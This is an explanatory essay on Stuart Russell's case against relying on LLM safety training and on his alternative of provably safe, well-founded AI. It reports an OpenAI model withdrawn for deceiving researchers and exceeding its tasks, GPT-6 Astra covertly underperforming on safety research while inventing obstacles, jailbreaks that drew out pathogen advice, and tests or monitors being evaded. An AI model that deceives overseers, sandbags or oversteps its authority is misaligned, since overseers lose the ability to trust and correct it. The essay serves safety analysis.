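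KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defense and two others. One alternated many rounds of attack and retraining. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently. Some of the defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries won 91 percent of games against the first defense, 81 percent against the second and 78 percent against the third. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

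Russell says such results suggest that superhuman performance "may sometimes be illusory." That is a little strong, since KataGo still easily beats almost anyone who doesn't know the trick. But a system that is excellent on average can fail badly in situations nobody thought to test, and a safety claim has to cover those situations. The result also complicates Russell's own argument, because KataGo has the same design as AlphaGo, his example of a traditional system with trained parts. Its search algorithm is well understood, but it did not make up for a trained network that misjudges rings of stones.

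### Safety training as a patch

Companies try to train bad behavior out of their models with human feedback, or by having a model criticize its own answers against written principles. Russell agreed that this makes harmful answers less frequent, though it does not eliminate them. He called the methods "highly porous" and said that if they were nuclear reactor designs they would "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently." One of his examples was an MIT exercise in which students needed only an hour to get chatbots to suggest potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to obtain them. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, he added that anyone can easily strip the safety training out of a model whose parameters are public.

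Russell objects to building AI first and making it safe afterwards. In the 2024 talk he compared trying to "make AI safe" to trying to make the contents of an alien spaceship harmless after it has landed. He wants designs that are safe by construction, so that in principle nobody needs to test them. He saw no obvious fix for LLMs other than giving up the idea that, in their present form, they are a good route to AGI.

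### Red lines and the burden of proof

In the December statement Russell reduced his policy to one principle. Developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release. Since "safe" is too vague to prove, he proposed starting with red lines, meaning a few kinds of behavior that are plainly unacceptable. His lists from 2023 and 2024 include:

- copying itself without permission
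- breaking into other computer systems
- advising terrorists on biological weapons
- divulging classified information
- defaming real people

A system that crossed a red line would have to come off the market at once. For open-source systems, this would apply to every copy, so copies would need to register themselves and carry code that lets a regulator shut them down. In 2024 Russell also proposed a violation detector that users cannot remove, as a backup to the proof. He said that a system could stay within every red line and still do harm.

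According to Russell, companies reply that nobody can make high-confidence statements about such systems, so a rule like this would hand the world to China. He answers that the companies chose a technology that makes such statements impossible. In his parable, the aviation industry abandons the Wright brothers' machine and breeds larger and larger birds. When the breeders ask for a certificate to carry passengers, the regulator points out that in every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean. The breeders then lobby Congress to get rid of the regulations.

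Some of the red lines would be much easier to enforce than others. Copying and intrusion happen on computers, so engineers can at least begin to specify them. Whether a sentence is defamatory depends on facts about a person and on what a court would decide. And a developer who doesn't know which information is classified can't prove that a model will never reveal it. Russell also uses "proof" loosely. He asks for it "as we do for medicines, and airplanes," but neither comes with a mathematical proof. Even by that looser standard, nobody knows how to give the required assurance for an LLM, so the rule would keep LLMs off the market for now. Russell accepts this, and told the Senate "so be it" if a provider can't show that its system meets the criteria.

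### OpenAI withdraws a model

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model planned as GPT-6.1 Astra because internal testing had shown that it did not meet safety standards, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help.

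"I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The episode is some evidence against his argument, because ordinary testing caught a bad model before release without anyone having to understand its internals. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself.

Earlier that month, Russell had asked for state certification instead. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He compared the idea to the safety car that slows a Formula 1 race. Russell replied in *The Guardian* and, as InternetUA reported, rejected the comparison because it makes safety depend on how much time a slowdown happens to provide. A new airliner flies when it has passed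 its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He noted that Amodei's essay also calls for certificates once models reach certain capabilities, which he considered close to his own red lines. He repeated the demand for state certification in October, according to InternetUA's account of his views after the withdrawal.

He also said the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems should be about one in 100 million per year. He said some company executives put the risk between one in ten and one in five.

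### Opening the box

The most direct reply to Russell is that interpretability researchers can learn how a black box works. They have made real progress, some of it in his own group. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) examines whether the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a top chess engine, looks ahead to future moves by itself, without the engine's search, or relies on rules of thumb.

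The researchers altered the network's internal activity one square at a time to see how this affected its choice of move. Changes on the squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect. They also found components that carry information from the squares of future moves back to the squares of earlier ones. Finally, they trained a simple probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to predict the best move two turns ahead. It was right 92 percent of the time in positions where the network saw a single best line of play. Nobody had programmed this look-ahead, which emerged in training.

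More recent work suggests that individual neurons may be easier to interpret than most researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the standard view that a single neuron mixes many unrelated concepts. He estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) likewise found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

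These findings make Russell's 2023 description of the internals as "largely impossible to understand" look too pessimistic, but they are still a long way from what his red lines require. Jenner and colleagues knew what they were looking for, because chess has known rules and strong engines can find the best line. Nobody has a comparable reference for checking an LLM's goals. Interpretability is also best at showing that something is present, such as look-ahead in a certain kind of position. To prove that a model will never break into another computer, a developer has to show that something is absent across every input, and knowing what each neuron does helps little with that.

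### Can training shape conduct broadly?

Another reply is that developers may not need to read a model's goals if they can reliably instill good ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) provides encouraging evidence. After older Claude models were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, their own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The training carried over even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

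This is better than Russell's word "porous" suggests. But when the team also trained models directly on cases resembling the test, scores on the test improved while results on separate audits did not. That should worry anyone designing a certificate, because a company that knows the test will be tempted to train for it. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly," and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some training transfers well but developers can't yet count on it.

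OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra, the model it did release, is more troubling. OpenAI's safety overview described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorized scope. Two months after the release, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as capabilities research and others as safety research. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items under the capabilities framing but only about 10 percent under the safety framing, and it did not mention that it was doing worse. Sol showed essentially no gap between the two.

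The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The model hid what it was doing from the people it worked for, and the company's monitors mostly failed to detect this, but the model need not have had bad values. OpenAI knows that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause, even though it built the model and could inspect every parameter. Russell described nearly the same situation to the Senate.

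### Would a drug trial do?

Russell repeatedly cites medicines as a model for regulation, but the comparison can be used against him. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of how it works. Regulators license drugs because trials show that the benefits outweigh the harms. A critic could ask why an LLM should need a proof based on its internals when trial evidence is enough for a drug.

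One answer is that trials alone would take too long to show that an AI system is safe enough. If something has gone right *n* times in a row, one can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody suffers a particular harm therefore puts the rate of that harm below about one in 1,000. That is often acceptable for a medicine, because it harms patients one at a time and a regulator can withdraw it. Russell's target for the risk of losing control of AI is one in 100 million per year. By the same formula, trials alone would need about 300 million years without a failure to show that a system meets that target.

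Aircraft engineers arrive at very low failure rates largely by calculation. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight only once in ten billion. The calculation depends on knowing what the parts are and that they fail independently, and end-to-end training provides neither kind of knowledge. Aviation therefore supports Russell's case much better than medicine does.

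The other answer is that lithium acts the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial, while Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust until the test was over. This fooled regulators for years. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but a capable enough model might work out for itself that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra's results show a model's effort changing with the stated purpose of the work, though they don't show a model working out that it is being tested. A certifying test also has a purpose that is stated or can be guessed.

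Cohen and colleagues saw no safe and reliable way to test long-term planning agents, because examiners may learn little from a test that gives such an agent no real chance to do damage, and a test that gives it that chance is dangerous. Instead of a licensing exam, they proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and control the resources needed to build them.

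## Well-founded AI: the alternative Russell proposes

Russell proposes that people build well-founded AI in place of the most dangerous agents, which would be banned. In 2022 he won a fellowship from AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, to develop well-founded AI with his Berkeley colleagues Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Russell explains that people can understand a well-founded system "in a rigorous way", including how it works, what knowledge and goals it has, and what it will do.

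Russell's 2023 slides also list what engineers would need to build a well-founded AI system. Its parts must have defined meanings, so that engineers can work out the behavior of the whole from the parts and how they fit together. The system must run on verified software, which has a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. It must also operate among computers that refuse to run uncertified programs.

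His slogan for this is "make safe AI," as opposed to making AI safe. The London Futurists podcast took the title of an interview, *Don't try to make AI safe*, from it. Engineers would first decide what they must be able to guarantee, then build only systems that allow the guarantee, instead of patching a finished system. Bridge building went through a similar change. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

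Neural networks would still handle raw perception, as Russell forecast in 2022. If a network classifies something in the middle of a lake as a pedestrian, the rest of the system can weigh that output against its stored knowledge about lakes. This protects against some errors but not all, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed.

### Programs that describe how data arise

A probabilistic program describes how some part of the world produces data and how likely each possibility is. A general-purpose algorithm then infers from real data what probably produced them.

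Russell's slides include a short program about fake accounts. The program assumes that there are around 1,000 people, give or take a factor of ten, and that about 95 percent of them are honest. Honest people have one login each, while dishonest people typically have about 100. When two logins with the same owner have done business with each other, one recommends the other 99 percent of the time. Given a record of transactions and recommendations, the algorithm can work out which logins probably share an owner, even though the program contains no instructions for catching cheats and doesn't specify the exact number of people. If the cheats change tactics, an engineer can edit the relevant line.

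### Detecting nuclear tests

Russell's most developed example is NET-VISA, which helps monitor compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. About 120 seismic stations send their detections to a data center in Vienna, where software has to work out which earthquakes or explosions caused them. The stations record many thousands of detections a day, and up to 90 percent are false. When Arora, Russell and Sudderth published *NET-VISA* in 2013, the center's existing software, Global Association, missed nearly a third of the events that mattered. About half of the events it reported were spurious, and a large team of analysts corrected its list.

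NET-VISA's model covers events, waves and detectors. In the model, events occur at random, about 4.6 per hour, and become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. For an event's location, the model puts 99.9 percent of the probability near past events and spreads the rest evenly over the globe, because a country could set off a bomb anywhere.

Each event can send out 14 kinds of wave. For each kind and each station, the model gives the chance that the station will detect the wave, which depends on the event's size, depth and distance. It also gives the wave's likely arrival time, direction and strength. The model includes each station's rate of false alarms and the chance that a real arrival will set off a second, spurious detection. The researchers took this structure from seismology and estimated its parameters from 2.5 months of past data.

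Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

The software looks for the set of events that makes the right-hand side largest. It begins by treating every detection as noise. It then uses the detections' times, directions and angles of arrival to estimate where and when waves began, and proposes candidate events there. Next, it alternates between two steps. It assigns each detection to the event that explains it best, and it tries 100 random changes to each event's location, depth, time and size, keeping the best. Finally, it deletes any event that is less probable than all its detections being noise.

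A station that detects nothing also provides evidence, which the older methods ignored. Suppose a station has a 90 percent chance of detecting a certain wave from a proposed event. If the station doesn't detect it, the event's score falls to a tenth of what it was. If the station makes a detection that fits the event 50 times better than it fits noise, the score rises by a factor of 0.9 × 50 = 45.

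Arora and colleagues tested both systems on a week of data they had not used to build the model. The table shows the share of the analysts' events that each system found.

| Magnitude | Number of events | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3–4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Unknown | 74 | 64.9% | 83.8% |
| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

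NET-VISA therefore missed about 60 percent fewer events without reporting more false ones. It also found real events that the analysts had missed. A denser American network had listed 132 events in the continental United States. Using only the treaty's stations, NET-VISA found 14.4 percent of them and the analysts found 3 percent.

The improvement lasted in daily use. The Vienna center began running NET-VISA alongside Global Association in 2017, and in 2018 all its analysts started using it to look for events the older software had missed. Over 13 months from July 2018, NET-VISA found 86 percent of the events in the analysts' final bulletin, while Global Association found 70 percent. About 53 percent of NET-VISA's events did not match the bulletin, compared with 56 percent for the older system. Some of these unmatched events may be real, because the bulletin leaves out events that too few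 stations recorded.

### What people can read in the model

*Model Visualization for NET-VISA* (2013) calls the model an explicit mathematical description of how the factors in seismic analysis relate to one another. This makes some mistakes easy to trace. In the 2013 test, NET-VISA did slightly worse than the older system on events more than 400 kilometers deep, though there were only 31 of them. Arora and colleagues could point to a likely cause in their model's assumption that events were equally probable at every depth down to 700 kilometers. The version in daily use has a map of past events that takes depth into account.

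People can also check a specific worry about how NET-VISA works. Some evaluators asked whether it would miss a bomb in a place with no history of earthquakes, since the model assigns a low probability to events there. For North Korea's 2013 test, the unlikely location lowered the event's score by 12.7 points, but with the evidence from the stations, the score was still 821.5. Engineers could test a trained network on examples from quiet regions, but they couldn't find its assumption about location written in any line they could read.

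This is evidence for Russell's approach, but it doesn't show that the approach beats deep learning. Global Association was a collection of hand-tuned rules from the 1990s, and the study did not include a trained network. NET-VISA also needed more human work than the idea of a general-purpose algorithm suggests. Russell wrote in 2022 that the first version, a probabilistic program, took only a few minutes to write. But its researchers then designed a special search because it was faster and more accurate than simple versions of a standard method, and the system took about seven years to reach daily use.

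It is also very far from general intelligence. People supplied every concept in it, including events, waves and false alarms, and it cannot invent new ones. Its only objective is to find the best explanation for a set of detections. It takes no actions in the world, and showing that an agent will act safely requires more than a readable model.

### How a guarantee would work

Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can check. For a self-driving car, the world model might cover braking distances and how fast pedestrians move, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision. The verifier would have to show that the car's controller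 stays within that limit in every situation the model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would offer. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. Probabilistic programs are a natural way to write the audited models. Since nobody could write a model of the economy or an ecosystem by hand, they suggest having LLMs write the programs and experts check them.

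Human behavior is harder to model, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be an AGI. The proposed solution is for the model to list everything a person might do, without predicting which they will do, and for the proof to hold in every case. This makes the guarantee stronger but can make the machine useless. For example, if a pedestrian might step into the road at any moment, a proof that a car will never hit anyone may hold only if the car stays parked.

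The model may also be wrong. In a simple example from the paper, the model errs with probability at most *ε* at each step, so a proof covering *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A machine that makes one decision per second makes about 31.5 million a year. Under this formula, meeting Russell's target of one in 100 million per year would require *ε* below about 3 in 10<sup>16</sup>. Many errors would be harmless, so the actual requirement is looser, but no amount of observation could confirm that a model of a city street errs so rarely.

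The framework also differs from well-founded AI in that a black box could qualify. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a guarantee can hold even if the AI system "remains uninterpretable," as long as the verifier can show that the system or its output meets the specification.

### Computers that check before they run

Even a perfect method for building safe AI would not stop someone from running an unsafe system. Russell told the Senate that policing the spread of software is essentially impossible, but that only a few companies can make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposed that the chips themselves check the software. At first they might only confirm that an authorized producer had signed it, as many web browsers already do.

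He would eventually replace signatures with proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula described in 1997. The producer attaches a proof that the program obeys a stated rule, such as never touching memory that belongs to other programs. The user's machine checks the proof before running the program, so the user doesn't have to trust the producer or a licensing agency. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and if someone has altered the program so that it breaks the rule, no valid proof can accompany it.

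Computers now run any software they have not identified as malicious. Under Russell's scheme, they would run only software they had confirmed to be safe. He called the change a "huge lift" and suggested that software companies speed it up by releasing new versions that work only on computers with this check.

The plan depends on having the right rule to prove. The code that runs an LLM mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Engineers could verify all of it without learning anything about the model's output, because the output depends on the parameters. So a chip could verify the arithmetic while the model produces instructions for making a nerve agent.

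### Can a proof cover the physical world?

Critics of these proposals object that a proof applies only to a mathematical description of a system. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification on its landing computer. They showed that the design had no internal errors, but not that the rover would land safely. A broken transistor could still have ruined the mission. Companies have spent enormous sums on self-driving cars, yet the cars do not come with a proof that they will not crash.

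Biology is even harder. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification for automated medical research could limit the danger of the molecules it identifies. But predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI capable of taking over would need to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But this last argument suggests only that an accurate model could exist inside a powerful network, and a verifier needs a model that people can read and trust.

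Conservative rules can sometimes avoid the problem. A DNA synthesis machine could reject every sequence that is not on a list of known harmless ones, without anyone having to simulate a body, but it would also reject most new medicines. Guarantees of this kind look most practical where people can tolerate a machine that often rejects requests.

Specifying correct behavior is a further difficulty. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits here are fundamental. Young shows that even simplified forms of checking a system's meaning belong to a class of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Supporters answer that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, since they can choose designs that are easy to verify. That answers the computational problem, but engineers must still decide what to prove.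 To forbid a chatbot from giving harmful advice, for example, someone must define harm and model what happens to people who follow the advice.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes formal verification and favors pursuing several approaches at once, but thinks many papers overstate what verification can do. That criticism seems fair for the more ambitious proposals.

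### The Bitter Lesson

A different objection is that well-founded AI will lose to less careful methods. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own knowledge into AI systems. This helps at first, he wrote, but general methods that can use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually do much better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The same has since happened in language, with LLMs.

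Russell has a partial answer, because he doesn't insist that people write the knowledge by hand. NET-VISA learned its parameters from data, and it uses search heavily. It also helped most with small events, where there was little evidence and knowledge of seismology mattered more. Only six nuclear tests are known to have taken place between 1999 and 2020, far too few for a neural network to learn from tests alone.

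But learning numbers within a structure that people designed is much easier than learning the structure itself, which general intelligence would require. Nobody has built a well-founded system with general abilities, or one that comes close to an LLM's range. Sutton's argument is about performance, so a slower method might still be worth choosing because it is safer. But companies have little reason to choose it while their competitors don't have to.

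### What the projects have produced

AI2050's *Stuart Russell* describes his project as an "alternative bet to modern deep learning" and lists five papers from 2023 and 2024. One improves inference in probabilistic programs, and another uses a neural network to write programs. Two concern reinforcement learning and coordination between agents, and the last is the study of look-ahead in a chess network. These papers are useful, but none presents a general-purpose agent, and the chess paper contributes to understanding trained networks rather than replacing them.

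The best-funded test of the broader idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million project at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, designed it to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI's outputs should be used only after a "gatekeeper" has checked them.

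The project has since changed direction. Ammann, its new director, reports in the May 2026 plan *Safeguarded AI* that the project moved £18 million from machine learning into tools for writing and checking proofs. AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it also cancelled a planned second round of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It now says events have disproved the project's assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

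A gatekeeper may still work, but the project now aims mainly to help society withstand powerful AI by securing the software and infrastructure around it, which is a more modest goal than controlling the AI itself. The project will end in late 2027.

### Proofs written by an opaque model

A major recent advance in verification came from the technology Russell wants to replace. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of the proof language Lean. Nobody has to read the whole proof, because Lean checks every step and people only need to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's Last Theorem.

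This is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for LLMs. If the model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine closely, so accepting a proof doesn't require trusting the model.

The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applied this to ordinary software. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic's researchers had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, and Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs build on fuzz tests, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every possible input up to a set size, while a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction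 of the possible inputs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They show that the programs will finish without crashing, making a memory error or failing one of their built-in checks, but not that the libraries always give the right answer.

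Russell should be able to accept proofs like these. One of the four research directions he recommended to the Senate was formal oracles, AI systems restricted to provably sound reasoning so that they cannot give incorrect answers. An opaque model whose only output is a checked proof comes close to that. People can trust what it produces, within the limits of the proof, even if they don't trust the model itself.

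People still have to trust the specification. Ammann points out that as AI does more of the proving, people rely more on the specifications and assumptions, which they must examine carefully. The specification for Fermat's theorem is one line that every mathematician agrees on, but one for a banking app might run to hundreds of pages. A malicious model could write an app that meets the whole specification while leaking customers' data in a way nobody thought to forbid.

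Checking a proof also doesn't show what else its author did. An agent working on its own for 11 days might misuse its access to other computers and still produce a perfect proof. It might also hold back effort, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research, and a checker cannot detect that a model could have written a proof but didn't. Checked proofs therefore do not make Claude well-founded, because they don't establish its goals or what it will do next.

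An opaque model might still help people build a well-founded system. It could write the probabilistic programs, prove that the parts fit together, and then play no role in running the result. The finished system could meet Russell's definition even though the opaque model did not, provided that people could understand the system, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Arora and colleagues described NET-VISA's model in a few pages, but a model of everything a general-purpose AI needs to know might be longer than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each line would have a defined meaning and a computer could check them all, but no person could read more than a small part.
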